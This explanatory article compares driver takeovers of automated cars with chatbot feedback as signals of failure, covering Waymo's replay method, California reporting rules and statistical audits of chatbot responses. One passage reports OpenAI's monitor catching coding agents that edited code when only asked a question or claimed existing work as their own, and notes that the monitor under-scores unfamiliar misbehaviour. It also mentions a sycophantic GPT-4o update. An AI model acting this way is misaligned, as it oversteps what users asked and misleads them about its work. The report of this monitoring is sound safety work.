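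Schwager and colleagues, most of whom work at Porsche, therefore asked the drivers. For a week, 17 Porsche employees commuted with a system that controls speed but not steering, and recorded a spoken explanation after each intervention. They intervened 3,335 times in 4,334 kilometres, or once every 1.7 minutes. The shares below give each driver equal weight.

| Reason | Share of interventions | Example |
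|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% | The driver wants to take a roundabout faster. |
| A situation the system was not built for | 27.7% | The driver has to give way or stop at a red light. |
| Wrong input data | 12.3% | The system misses the car ahead or misreads a speed limit. |
| Accidental, unknown or other | 6.0% | The driver touches a control by mistake. |

About 12 percent of takeovers were responses to a failure if only wrong input data counts as one, and 40 percent were if situations outside the system's design also count. Many of the drivers' preferences were for something illegal. By the study's figures, about a fifth of all takeovers came from drivers who wanted to exceed the speed limit on a straight road, so a team that counted every takeover as a failure would record obeying the limit as one of the system's most common faults.

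Takeovers were a better guide to satisfaction. Drivers who intervened more often per minute were less satisfied with the system (a correlation of −0.60). The correlation was weaker, at −0.32, for interventions in situations the system was not built for, and the researchers suggest that drivers forgive limits they know about. With only 17 drivers, though, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. Habits also varied a great deal, with six drivers making more than 80 percent of the interventions to delay slowing for a lower speed limit.

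### Sorting 16,446 takeovers

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, sorted a much larger collection of takeovers that had no spoken explanations. Their dataset, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each clip combines video of the road with the car's measurements, from ten seconds before the driver-assistance system switches off to ten seconds after.

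Wang and Zhou first used automatic rules to flag likely turns, lane changes and stops. Reviewers then watched the video alongside the measurements and assigned each clip to a group.

| What the clip showed | Clips |
|---|---|
| The car kept to its lane or followed another car | 6,329 |
| A turn | 4,192 |
| A stop for a traffic light, stop sign or similar | 3,090 |
| A lane change | 2,581 |
| An unusual or unclear scene | 254 |

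Turns, stops and lane changes made up 60 percent of the collection. Wang and Zhou kept 6,206 clips from the first group for their main analysis. Team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the first labels, and the two sets of labels matched in 79.4 percent of cases (a kappa of 0.53). About one clip in five could therefore have ended up in a different group, even with video.

Some of the excluded clips show system failures. If a driver swerves into the next lane because the system isn't slowing for the car ahead, the clip is excluded as a lane change. A driver who brakes at a red light may have planned to, or may have expected the system to stop and realised late that it wouldn't. Wang and Zhou also left out roundabouts and places where roadworks shift the lanes, which are difficult for an automated system. These exclusions make sense for a study of how people brake behind other cars,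 but a count of system failures based on the remaining clips would be too low.

To find dangerous cases, Wang and Zhou ran a separate screen of 5,781 takeovers at more than 3 metres per second, or about 11 kilometres per hour. They looked for takeovers with an extreme value on at least one of nine measurements, such as braking harder than 5 metres per second squared or being less than two seconds from a collision if neither car changed speed. Reviewers then labelled 749 cases, some with more than one label. They found rapid closing on a car ahead in 43.1 percent, a sharp bend in 16.3 percent and another vehicle cutting in suddenly in 10.9 percent.

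These percentages describe only the cases the screen selected, so they don't show how often assisted driving is dangerous. Four of the nine thresholds pick out roughly the most extreme 2 percent of takeovers, and would do so even if every takeover were safe. Eight of the nine measurements also cover only the seconds after the system switched off, when the driver was in control. The review could therefore include a nervous driver's needless hard braking but miss a real error that a driver noticed early and corrected gently. A chatbot team that reviewed only its angriest complaints would make the same kind of selection.

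### Comparing the system with a human driver

Wang and Zhou also asked whether the assisted car had approached the car ahead differently from how a person would. They used the Gazis-Herman-Rothery model, a formula for how drivers follow other cars, and fitted it to 822 cases in which the driver kept following the same car for at least five seconds after taking over. The model depends on looming, which measures how quickly the remaining gap is closing:

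looming = closing speed ÷ gap

braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × looming

The units are metres and seconds, and the model reacts after 0.34 seconds. In an invented example, a car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour) is 30 metres behind another car and closing at 3 metres per second. Looming is 0.1, and the formula gives braking of about 1.6 metres per second squared.

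To judge the system, the researchers start the model from the assisted car's real position and speed one second earlier. They give it the recorded movement of the car ahead and compare the resulting looming with the real looming. Suppose both cars in the example hold their speeds for that second. Looming rises to 0.11, whereas the model's braking would have reduced it to about 0.07. The difference of 0.04 is the excess looming, which is large compared with the study's median of 0.0036.

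Drivers were more likely to take over when excess looming was high. Among 1,887 episodes in which a car closed on the one ahead, including 308 disengagements, each additional 0.01 of excess looming was associated with about 20 percent higher odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second. But adding excess looming to predictions based on speed and distance raised accuracy only from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

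Excess looming is useful because it describes how the system drove before the driver took over, so engineers can also calculate it for approaches that nobody interrupted. But it only compares the system with average human braking, and a system that brakes later than most people may still be safe. The model of human braking also comes from drivers who had just taken over, some of them in a hurry. Wang and Zhou point out that their recordings can't show what would have happened if the system had stayed on.

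### Replaying the scene without the driver

Waymo, which develops driverless cars, had addressed that question in 2020 with counterfactual simulation, which replays a scene as if the driver had not intervened. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, applied it to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. The method has four steps:

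1. Engineers give the driving software the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data from the moment of the takeover, and simulate what it would have done next. They use the software version that was in the car that day.
2. They check whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded position of anyone else.
3. If it would have, they replace the other person's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
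4. If the two still touch, they estimate how serious the impact would have been.

The third step prevents false alarms. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and keeps the car at its original speed. The driver behind has no reason to brake, so a simple replay of the software's slowing would show that driver rear-ending the car. If the car had actually slowed, the driver behind would probably have slowed too.

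More than 99.9 percent of disengagements led to no simulated contact. Waymo counted 20 real contacts, including one in a further 65,000 miles without an operator, and 27 disengagements that would have led to contact. Two of the real contacts would have been worse without the operator, so Schwall and colleagues moved them to the simulated group, leaving 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. They expected none of the 47 to cause severe injuries. Counting only real contacts would have missed more than half of these events. The total number of disengagements would have been far too high a count, since 29 contacts at a rate below 0.1 percent imply more than 29,000 disengagements.

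The simulation results depend on assumptions about how other road users would react. The model gives each road user a single response, though a distracted driver might react late or not at all. In one case, a car was coming the wrong way at night. The researchers assumed that its driver was impaired and would not swerve, and the simulation ended in a collision. Some simulated contacts might therefore never have happened, and some takeovers that looked unnecessary may have prevented a crash. The researchers also left out any collisions after the first. Checking only for contact is a narrow test, since a car can frighten a cyclist without touching them. Waymo said it also checked its simulations for near misses.

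Waymo now operates in 13 areas of the United States and carries passengers without a driver, so those trips have no driver takeovers to study. Evidence of failure has to come from other sources, such as crashes. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) reports an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The institute also found that the federal system for monitoring such vehicles needs improvement.

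Crash rates don't reveal every problem. In November 2026, California banned Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*) after its cars had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

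### California's disengagement reports

For more than a decade, California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing automated cars to report their disengagements every year. Journalists and researchers used the reports to judge how well the cars drove. According to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, Google attributed 272 of the 341 disengagements in an early report to technology failures and the other 69 to drivers who took over for safety reasons.

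The DMV didn't prescribe categories of causes, so researchers devised their own (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, 2021). The federal government was still working on an initial list of causes for U.S. DOT's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024).

The reports are also easy to misread. Song and colleagues summarise earlier studies of all reported disengagements, which found that between 0.5 and 0.8 percent led to a crash. Their own study looked only at 168 crashes of automated cars, and in that sample a collision immediately followed 68 percent of disengagements. They also warn that the test cars' crash rates don't reflect how safely the systems drive, because human operators were intervening.

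A low disengagement rate can also have several causes. The system may have driven well, the company may have chosen easy roads, or its operators may have waited longer before stepping in. If regulators rewarded low rates, companies would have a reason to discourage cautious takeovers, which would make testing more dangerous. In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which covers more than 9 million test miles, the California DMV said that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

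Official descriptions of what companies had to report also differ. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives a narrower definition, limited to technology failures and takeovers required for safety. A company that followed the narrower definition would have reported fewer disengagements for the same driving.

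In April 2026 the state adopted new rules that end disengagement reports, which the DMV said "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The replacements are these:

- system failures, meaning malfunctions that prevent the system from driving reliably, including each case in which a test driver took over because of one
- immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it
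- hard braking during tests on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more, if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second
- crashes, miles driven and notices from police officers who see a car break a traffic law

Companies must also submit a safety case, a document setting out evidence that the car is safe, according to the law firm Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The California DMV is phasing in parts of the rules, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

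The new reports should contain fewer false alarms, but they may miss some real errors. If a fully working system misjudges a gap and the test driver gently corrects it, there may be no malfunction, hard braking or crash to report. The ordering chatbot's quality gate in Zhang and colleagues' study missed faults for a similar reason. Hard braking is also a noisy label, because a car should brake hard if a child runs into the road.

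### How driving differs from chat

Drivers who use an assistance system have a duty to supervise it. Waymo also chose operators with good driving records, trained them, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. Nobody requires chatbot users to check answers. The lack of a takeover is therefore a more reliable sign of acceptable driving than the lack of a thumbs-down is of a correct answer, though even a careful driver can miss a problem.

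Drivers can also see most of the errors that matter by looking at the road. In 97 of the cases that Wang and Zhou reviewed, a car was visible ahead on the video but was missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded data. A driver could see that car without knowing anything about sensors. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug or a contract often has nothing comparable to check the answer against.

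Harm on the road also follows quickly. In about three quarters of the cases in Wang and Zhou's data where a car was still closing on the one ahead, it returned to its earlier safety margin or stopped closing within five seconds of disengagement. A 20-second clip is therefore usually long enough to include the danger and its outcome, whereas the harm from a chatbot's wrong visa advice can take weeks to appear.

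Measurements of distance, speed and braking help engineers check a driver's judgement because they don't depend on whether the driver was annoyed. The nearest equivalent in chat is running code to see whether it works. For most other answers, the log contains measurements such as length and response time, which don't show whether the answer was true.

Replay is easier for chat in one respect. A takeover stops the system before it has finished, so engineers have to simulate the rest, whereas a disputed answer is already complete in the log. (Interrupting a software agent is more like a takeover, because it cuts the work short.) But it is hard to simulate what the user would have done with the answer. Over a few seconds, another driver can do little except brake, swerve or carry on, while a person with bad legal advice might ignore it, ask a friend or sign a contract. Liang and colleagues could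 simulate their customers' choices because they had defined what each customer needed.

Finally, a dangerous driving error that nobody corrects may cause a crash, which is usually reported. Companies reported 927 crashes of automated vehicles to the federal government in the 12 months before a California hearing in June 2026. Crash reports leave out errors that happen to end harmlessly, but they can include errors the driver didn't notice before the crash. Chatbot companies have no comparable record of harm from wrong answers.

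### A takeover and a thumbs-down

The same questions apply to a takeover and a thumbs-down. In one invented case, the driver from the earlier example brakes when the gap to the car ahead has shrunk to 27 metres. In another, a user asks a chatbot whether a discounted ticket for the six o'clock train is valid on the five o'clock train. The chatbot says it is, and the user presses thumbs-down without giving a reason.

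| Question | Takeover | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person act for a reason unrelated to the response? | Probably not. There was no turn, lane change or red light. | Unclear. The user may have disliked the tone or pressed the wrong button. |
| What does independent evidence show? | The car was closing at 3 metres per second, and a typical driver would already have braked. | The railway's conditions say that the ticket is valid only on the six o'clock train. |
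| What would have followed without the person's action? | In a replay, the system starts braking a second later and the gap never falls below 21 metres. | A user who trusted the answer could have had to pay a penalty fare. |
| Was it a failure? | Not if the standard is avoiding contact. It was if the car had to stay at least one second behind. | Yes, because the answer was false. |

The takeover looks more alarming than the thumbs-down, but the system would have avoided a collision. The human-braking model and the replay lead to different conclusions because the model compares the system with ordinary drivers, while the replay shows only whether there would have been contact. The unexplained thumbs-down marks a definite error. The reviewer could establish that without knowing the user's reason only because the railway publishes its ticket conditions.

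Two of the engineers' steps carry over well. A chatbot team can remove actions that had nothing to do with the quality of the answer, such as a changed request or an accidental press. It should still check a sample of what it removes, since a user may change a request because the first answer was useless, just as a driver may change lanes to escape the system's mistake. The team can also ask what would have happened if the user had believed the answer and acted on it. This helps separate harmless slips from dangerous advice, although the team will often have to judge the outcome rather than simulate it.

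Chat has no general equivalent of the physical measurements, so a team can't screen millions of answers for danger the way Wang and Zhou screened takeovers for hard braking. It also has no equivalent of the crash report to reveal silent failures.

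## From signals to confirmed failures

A chatbot doesn't produce a crash report when it gives a bad answer, so someone has to judge responses one at a time. Because an expert who spends ten minutes on each can judge fewer than 50 in a working day, the chatbot team has to choose carefully which ones to review.

### Preparing the cases

The reviewer first matches the signal to the response it refers to. Suppose a chatbot draws up a household budget, leaves out the electricity bill and then answers three questions about savings. If the user then types "these totals can't be right", the fault is in the first response, so the reviewer needs to see the earlier conversation. If the reviewer still can't tell which response the user meant, they should attach the complaint to the whole conversation. The record should also include the model version, its standing instructions and the tools it had, so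 that the reviewer can distinguish a weakness in the model from a fault like the misrouting that affected Claude in 2025.

The team then merges duplicates and removes accidental and abusive feedback. One annoyed user may press thumbs-down, ask for a new answer and type a correction, which makes three signals about one bad response. When different users complain about the same fault, the team should group their cases without deleting any. One example is enough to start a repair, but a wrong visa rule given to 500 people is 500 failures. If a campaign produces a thousand reports of one response, the team only needs to review that response once.

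A language model or a junior reviewer can sort the remaining cases by likely cause, which determines who looks at each case and how soon. A suspected dosage error goes to a clinician the same day, while a complaint about frozen audio goes to the engineers who run the servers. This sorting is provisional, since a complaint that sounds like a matter of taste ("way too long") may be about an answer that ignored a word limit.

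With agents, the first clue to a failure can come from the user or from the agent's own behaviour. TRACE relies on the user, treating a thumbs-down or an abrupt exit as strong evidence of dissatisfaction. In tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI instead used a monitoring program to give each coding session a category of misbehaviour and a severity from 0 to 4. The company then grouped the flagged sessions by the user's situation and what the agent had done wrong. After human review, these groups covered 86.4 percent of the flags. In some sessions the agent changed code when the user was only asking a question, which many users would notice. In others it acted as though existing work were its own, which a user could easily miss.

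### Reaching a verdict

The reviewer next decides whether the response failed, using a written standard specific enough for two people to apply the same way. "The answer should be accurate" is too vague. A usable rule for factual questions might be that a response fails if it contains a false statement that could change what the user does, and that the reviewer must name a source that contradicts that statement. Two people should judge some of the cases independently, since frequent disagreement suggests that the standard needs rewriting.

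A standard that works for one kind of request may not work for another. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also planted errors in creative writing, but human checkers agreed that only 59 percent of the 32 altered pieces were invalid, compared with 92 percent of the technical answers. Reversing a piece of logic usually breaks a program but may leave a story acceptable. The researchers left creative writing out of their main results.

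Reviewers also need to be able to say that they can't judge a case. In the same researchers' manual check of whether revisions had fixed the planted errors, the annotators did not know the subject well enough to judge 16 of 110 cases. A company should pass such cases to someone who knows the subject, because leaving them out would bias the results towards easy topics.

The reviewer should not know how the user rated the response. Reviewers may keep looking for a fault if they know the user complained, and may be more lenient if they know the user praised the response. The team can prevent this by mixing thumbs-down, thumbs-up and unrated responses in one queue and showing each conversation only up to the response under review.

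But blind review also hides useful information. The user's next message may contain a fact that the reviewer lacks, and model judges often fail to recognise a repaired answer when they can't see the complaint. The team can therefore record two verdicts, one before the reviewer reads what the user wrote and one after. The final verdict is better for deciding what to repair, but the blind one is better for comparing groups because most unrated responses have no complaint to help the reviewer. If users' comments often reveal failures that reviewers had missed, reviewers are probably missing similar failures among the unrated responses.

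### Cause and seriousness

The reviewer should record the cause of a confirmed failure separately from its seriousness. A chatbot that reads 03/04 as March 4 when the user means 3 April makes the same mistake in a pub quiz as in a medicine schedule, but only the mistake in the schedule could hurt someone. The user's anger is a poor guide to seriousness, since people can be furious when a chatbot correctly refuses a request, and can also be grateful for an answer that gives them the wrong dose.

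Severity scores can also hide new kinds of failure. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read agent sessions that the monitor has scored 3 or 4. On 21 real sessions that staff had labelled severity 3, the monitor gave at least that score 97.6 percent of the time. To test it on unfamiliar misbehaviour, OpenAI removed the relevant category from its instructions. The monitor then scored 95 percent of severity 3 cases at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3. Reviewers who read only the top scores would therefore miss many new kinds of failure. OpenAI is developing further stages to pick out unusual cases scored 1 or 2. A chatbot team could also reserve some reviewer time for low-scoring cases that fit no known cause.

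### Turning failures into tests

To turn a confirmed failure into a test, the team removes personal details, keeps the conversation up to the point of failure and writes down what a correct response must contain. In the earlier example of the discounted train ticket, the response must say that the ticket is valid only on the six o'clock train. A chatbot's answers vary, so the team should run the test several times on each new version. A test for a mistaken refusal should be paired with a similar request that the model ought to refuse. Otherwise, a model that complies with every request would pass.

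Agents are harder to test because their actions change files and affect other systems. OpenAI built a simulator that produces the replies an agent would get from its tools, based on the exact state of the code during the original session. When another model compared real sessions with simulated ones, it picked the real one 52.5 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models, also include results from tests based on user complaints. OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error, removes identifying details and has the new model respond. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model made any factual error and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged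 ones. The improvement was greatest at very low reasoning settings. OpenAI included the same test in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) compares new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced in ChatGPT. A language model with web access checked responses to three sets of prompts for factual errors. The table shows how far the error rate fell.

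| Prompts | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Typical ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts | About 30% | About 60% |
| Conversations that users had flagged for factual errors | About 30% | About 60% |
| Difficult medical, legal and financial questions | Over 60% | About 60% |

Luna improved twice as much on the difficult professional questions as on the flagged conversations, so the gain on one set of prompts can't be used to estimate the gain on another.

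The size of an improvement also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. On conversations that users had flagged, OpenAI found GPT-5.5's claims 23 percent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, which probably means the share of wrong claims fell by 23 percent. But its responses contained an error only 3 percent less often, because GPT-5.5 made more claims in each response. In an invented example, a model makes 20 claims per response and gets 1 percent of them wrong. If errors are independent, 18.2 percent of its responses contain one. A newer model that makes 25 claims per response and gets 0.77 percent wrong has an error in 17.6 percent of its responses. The more accurate claims help a user who wants one fact but do very little for a user who needs the whole answer to be right.

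### Why these tests can't give an overall error rate

OpenAI warns that results on flagged conversations do not measure how often ChatGPT makes mistakes in normal use. The company chose these conversations because an earlier model had apparently failed in them, so they are much harder than average. If it kept only confirmed failures, the earlier model's failure rate on the test would be 100 percent. The test also leaves out errors that users don't notice, so a new model's score could improve even if it made more of them.

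Comparisons between models are more reliable, but how the team chooses conversations can distort them too. Suppose models A and B each get 5 percent of questions wrong, but on different questions. A test based on complaints about A will consist largely of questions that A gets wrong, so B will look far better. This may explain some of the improvement OpenAI reports, since the flagged conversations come from users of its earlier models. The size of the effect depends on how many of those conversations involved the model used for comparison, which OpenAI does not specify.

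Some flags will also be mistaken. If a user flagged a correct statement and nobody checked the complaint, a new model that repeats the statement would appear to have repeated an error. Counting all factual errors avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the user's judgement.

Results from tests based on difficult cases can also differ from results in live use. In simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI found that 9.9 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke company policies, compared with 3.3 percent for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tested the model with real users. Such responses may be too rare for a live experiment to detect a change, or the test may have exposed a weakness that rarely appears in real conversations. OpenAI said it would investigate.

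### An audit of a million responses

To estimate how often a chatbot fails, a team also has to check responses that nobody complained about. In the invented chatbot's million monthly responses, users gave 2,900 a thumbs-down and 10,000 a thumbs-up, and left 987,100 unrated. The team picks 300 at random from each group for blind review.

| Group | Responses | Failures in 300 reviews | Failure rate | Estimated failures | Standard error |
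|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | 2,900 | 103 | 34.3% | 1,000 | 80 |
| Thumbs-up | 10,000 | 18 | 6.0% | 600 | 140 |
| Unrated | 987,100 | 15 | 5.0% | 49,400 | 12,400 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 136 | 5.1% | 51,000 | 12,400 |

The estimated number of failures in each group is the group's size multiplied by its failure rate, and the total is the sum of the three. Dividing the 136 failures by the 900 reviews would give a failure rate of 15 percent, which is three times too high. Thumbs-down responses make up a third of the reviews but only 0.3 percent of the traffic.

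If p is a group's failure rate and n the number of reviews, the standard error of its estimated failures is

group size × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

For the unrated group, the standard error is 987,100 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 300), or about 12,400. The standard error of the total is the square root of the sum of the three squared errors, which is also about 12,400 because the other two groups contribute so little. The unrated group accounts for 97 percent of the estimated failures and almost all of the uncertainty. Each failure that reviewers find in it adds about 3,300 to the estimated total, compared with about 10 for each failure found among the thumbs-down responses.

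The 95 percent confidence interval for the total is wide, from roughly 27,000 to 75,000, but the thumbs-downs alone could not have provided even a rough estimate. The audit also lets us estimate recall, since about 1,000 of the 51,000 failures, or 2 percent, drew a thumbs-down. It does not establish that praised responses are worse than unrated ones, because the difference between 6 and 5 percent is only about half its standard error.

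### Finding failures and counting them

The same 900 reviews could serve different aims.

| How the team uses 900 reviews | Failures it can expect to find | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 300 from each group | 136 | 12,400 |
| A random sample of all responses | 46 | 7,300 |
| Thumbs-down responses only | 309 | No estimate possible |

Flagged responses yield about seven times as many failures per review as unrated ones, so a team that wants to find and repair faults should review those. To estimate how many failures there are, a team should put almost all its effort into the unrated group or draw a random sample from the whole log. Reviewing 300 responses from each group is a compromise. It also includes enough praised responses to show what kinds of failure users like, which reviewing only complaints would mostly miss.

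A small audit can easily miss a large improvement. If the developer halved the failure rate and repeated the audit with 300 reviews per group, the expected drop of about 25,000 failures would be only 1.6 times its standard error. Cutting the first estimate's standard error to a quarter of its size, about 3,100, would take 4,800 reviews of unrated responses.

Random samples can miss rare dangers. If reviewers found no life-threatening advice in the 300 unrated responses, up to about 1 percent of the group, or 9,800 responses, could still contain some. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000 Claude conversations, so a random sample of 300 would probably include none. Searching for particular topics, or reviewing every safety report, is more likely to find these cases. The team must then weight the cases according to how it selected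 them, or leave them out of the count.

### Experts and model reviewers

Even accurate reviewers can produce a misleading count when failures are uncommon. If reviewers wrongly fail 2 percent of sound responses, they add about 19,000 false failures to the total. A larger sample would not reduce this error. In the audit, the error would come from only about six mistaken verdicts among the unrated responses, so a second person on the team should check every apparent failure in that group and a sample of the responses that passed.

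A language model can read far more responses than experts can, but its mistakes limit how much the extra responses improve an estimate of the failure rate. Suppose a model detects 80 percent of failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound responses. It reads 10,000 random responses, and experts judge another 300 to measure the model's two error rates. After the Rogan-Gladen correction for those errors, the estimated failure rate has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Using only the experts' verdicts on the 300 responses would give a smaller standard error of 1.3 points. The model's verdicts would improve the estimate only if the model were more accurate, experts checked more of its work, or the team combined both sets of verdicts.

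The same model would be more useful for finding failures. About 46 percent of the responses it flagged would be failures, compared with 34 percent of those given a thumbs-down, and many would be failures no user had noticed. But it would miss a fifth of all failures, perhaps including those that only the user knows enough to recognize. The team therefore has reason to keep reviewing complaints about responses that the model doesn't flag.

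### Better signals from users

Users can judge advice better once they know how it turned out, as in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop. A company could therefore ask a random sample of users a week later whether the advice had worked. But people forget, and those who had trouble may be more likely to reply. If 5 percent of the users asked had trouble, and 20 percent of those users replied compared with 7 percent of the rest, about 13 percent of the replies would report trouble. The replies would also miss any errors that users never discovered. A follow-up question about a medical or marital problem may be unwelcome, and sending it requires the company to keep a link between the person and the conversation.

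Asking a random sample of users for an immediate rating would reduce the bias towards people who like giving feedback, if most of them answered. The interruption annoys people, though, so the company can't ask often. This method would measure satisfaction more accurately, but users would still approve of flattery and of errors they couldn't see.

After withdrawing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI said it planned to let interested users try some models and give direct feedback before launch. Volunteers may write detailed reports that expose new faults. But they are likely to differ from ordinary users, so the share who complain would be a poor estimate of the failure rate.

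Combining signals can help the team prioritize responses for review. In the invented chatbot, a thumbs-down raises the chance of failure from 5 to 34 percent. Suppose a typed correction is four times as likely after a failure as after a sound response. If the two signals were independent, a response with both would have a 68 percent chance of being a failure. But the signals often share a cause. A user who refuses to believe that 0.999… equals 1 may press thumbs-down and also type "that's wrong", so the second signal adds little evidence of failure. The team can measure the actual failure rate by auditing a sample of responses that drew both signals. Requiring both signals would also exclude most failures, since many users who type a correction never press the button.

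### Privacy limits

A random audit requires someone to read conversations that users did not submit as feedback. In the example, nearly all the failures are in unrated conversations, where users have the strongest reason to expect privacy. A company that lets its staff read only submitted conversations can find many failures but cannot properly count failures across all conversations.

Researchers can instead have a program read the conversations. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic tool in which a language model classifies conversations and describes groups of similar ones. The researchers worked from these descriptions and did not view user data without permission. With Clio, they could study far more conversations than people could have read. But they could not check most of the model's classifications against the original text, and privacy restrictions limited them to single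 conversations. If a user followed bad advice and described the result in a new chat, the researchers could not connect the two chats.

Removing personal details before review protects users but can make correct responses look like failures. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with its predecessor on typical ChatGPT prompts, the newer model seemed to fabricate facts more often. The company suspects that removing identifying details caused some of these apparent fabrications. For example, if the process deletes a date from the user's message, a response that correctly repeats the date may look invented.

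A company could also ask a random sample of users for permission to review their conversations. Reviewers could then read the full text and ask the users what happened afterward. But people with the most sensitive questions would be the most likely to refuse, and those who agreed might avoid such questions while they knew someone could read them. The resulting count would be less reliable for medical, legal and personal advice than for everyday requests such as recipes and spreadsheet formulas.
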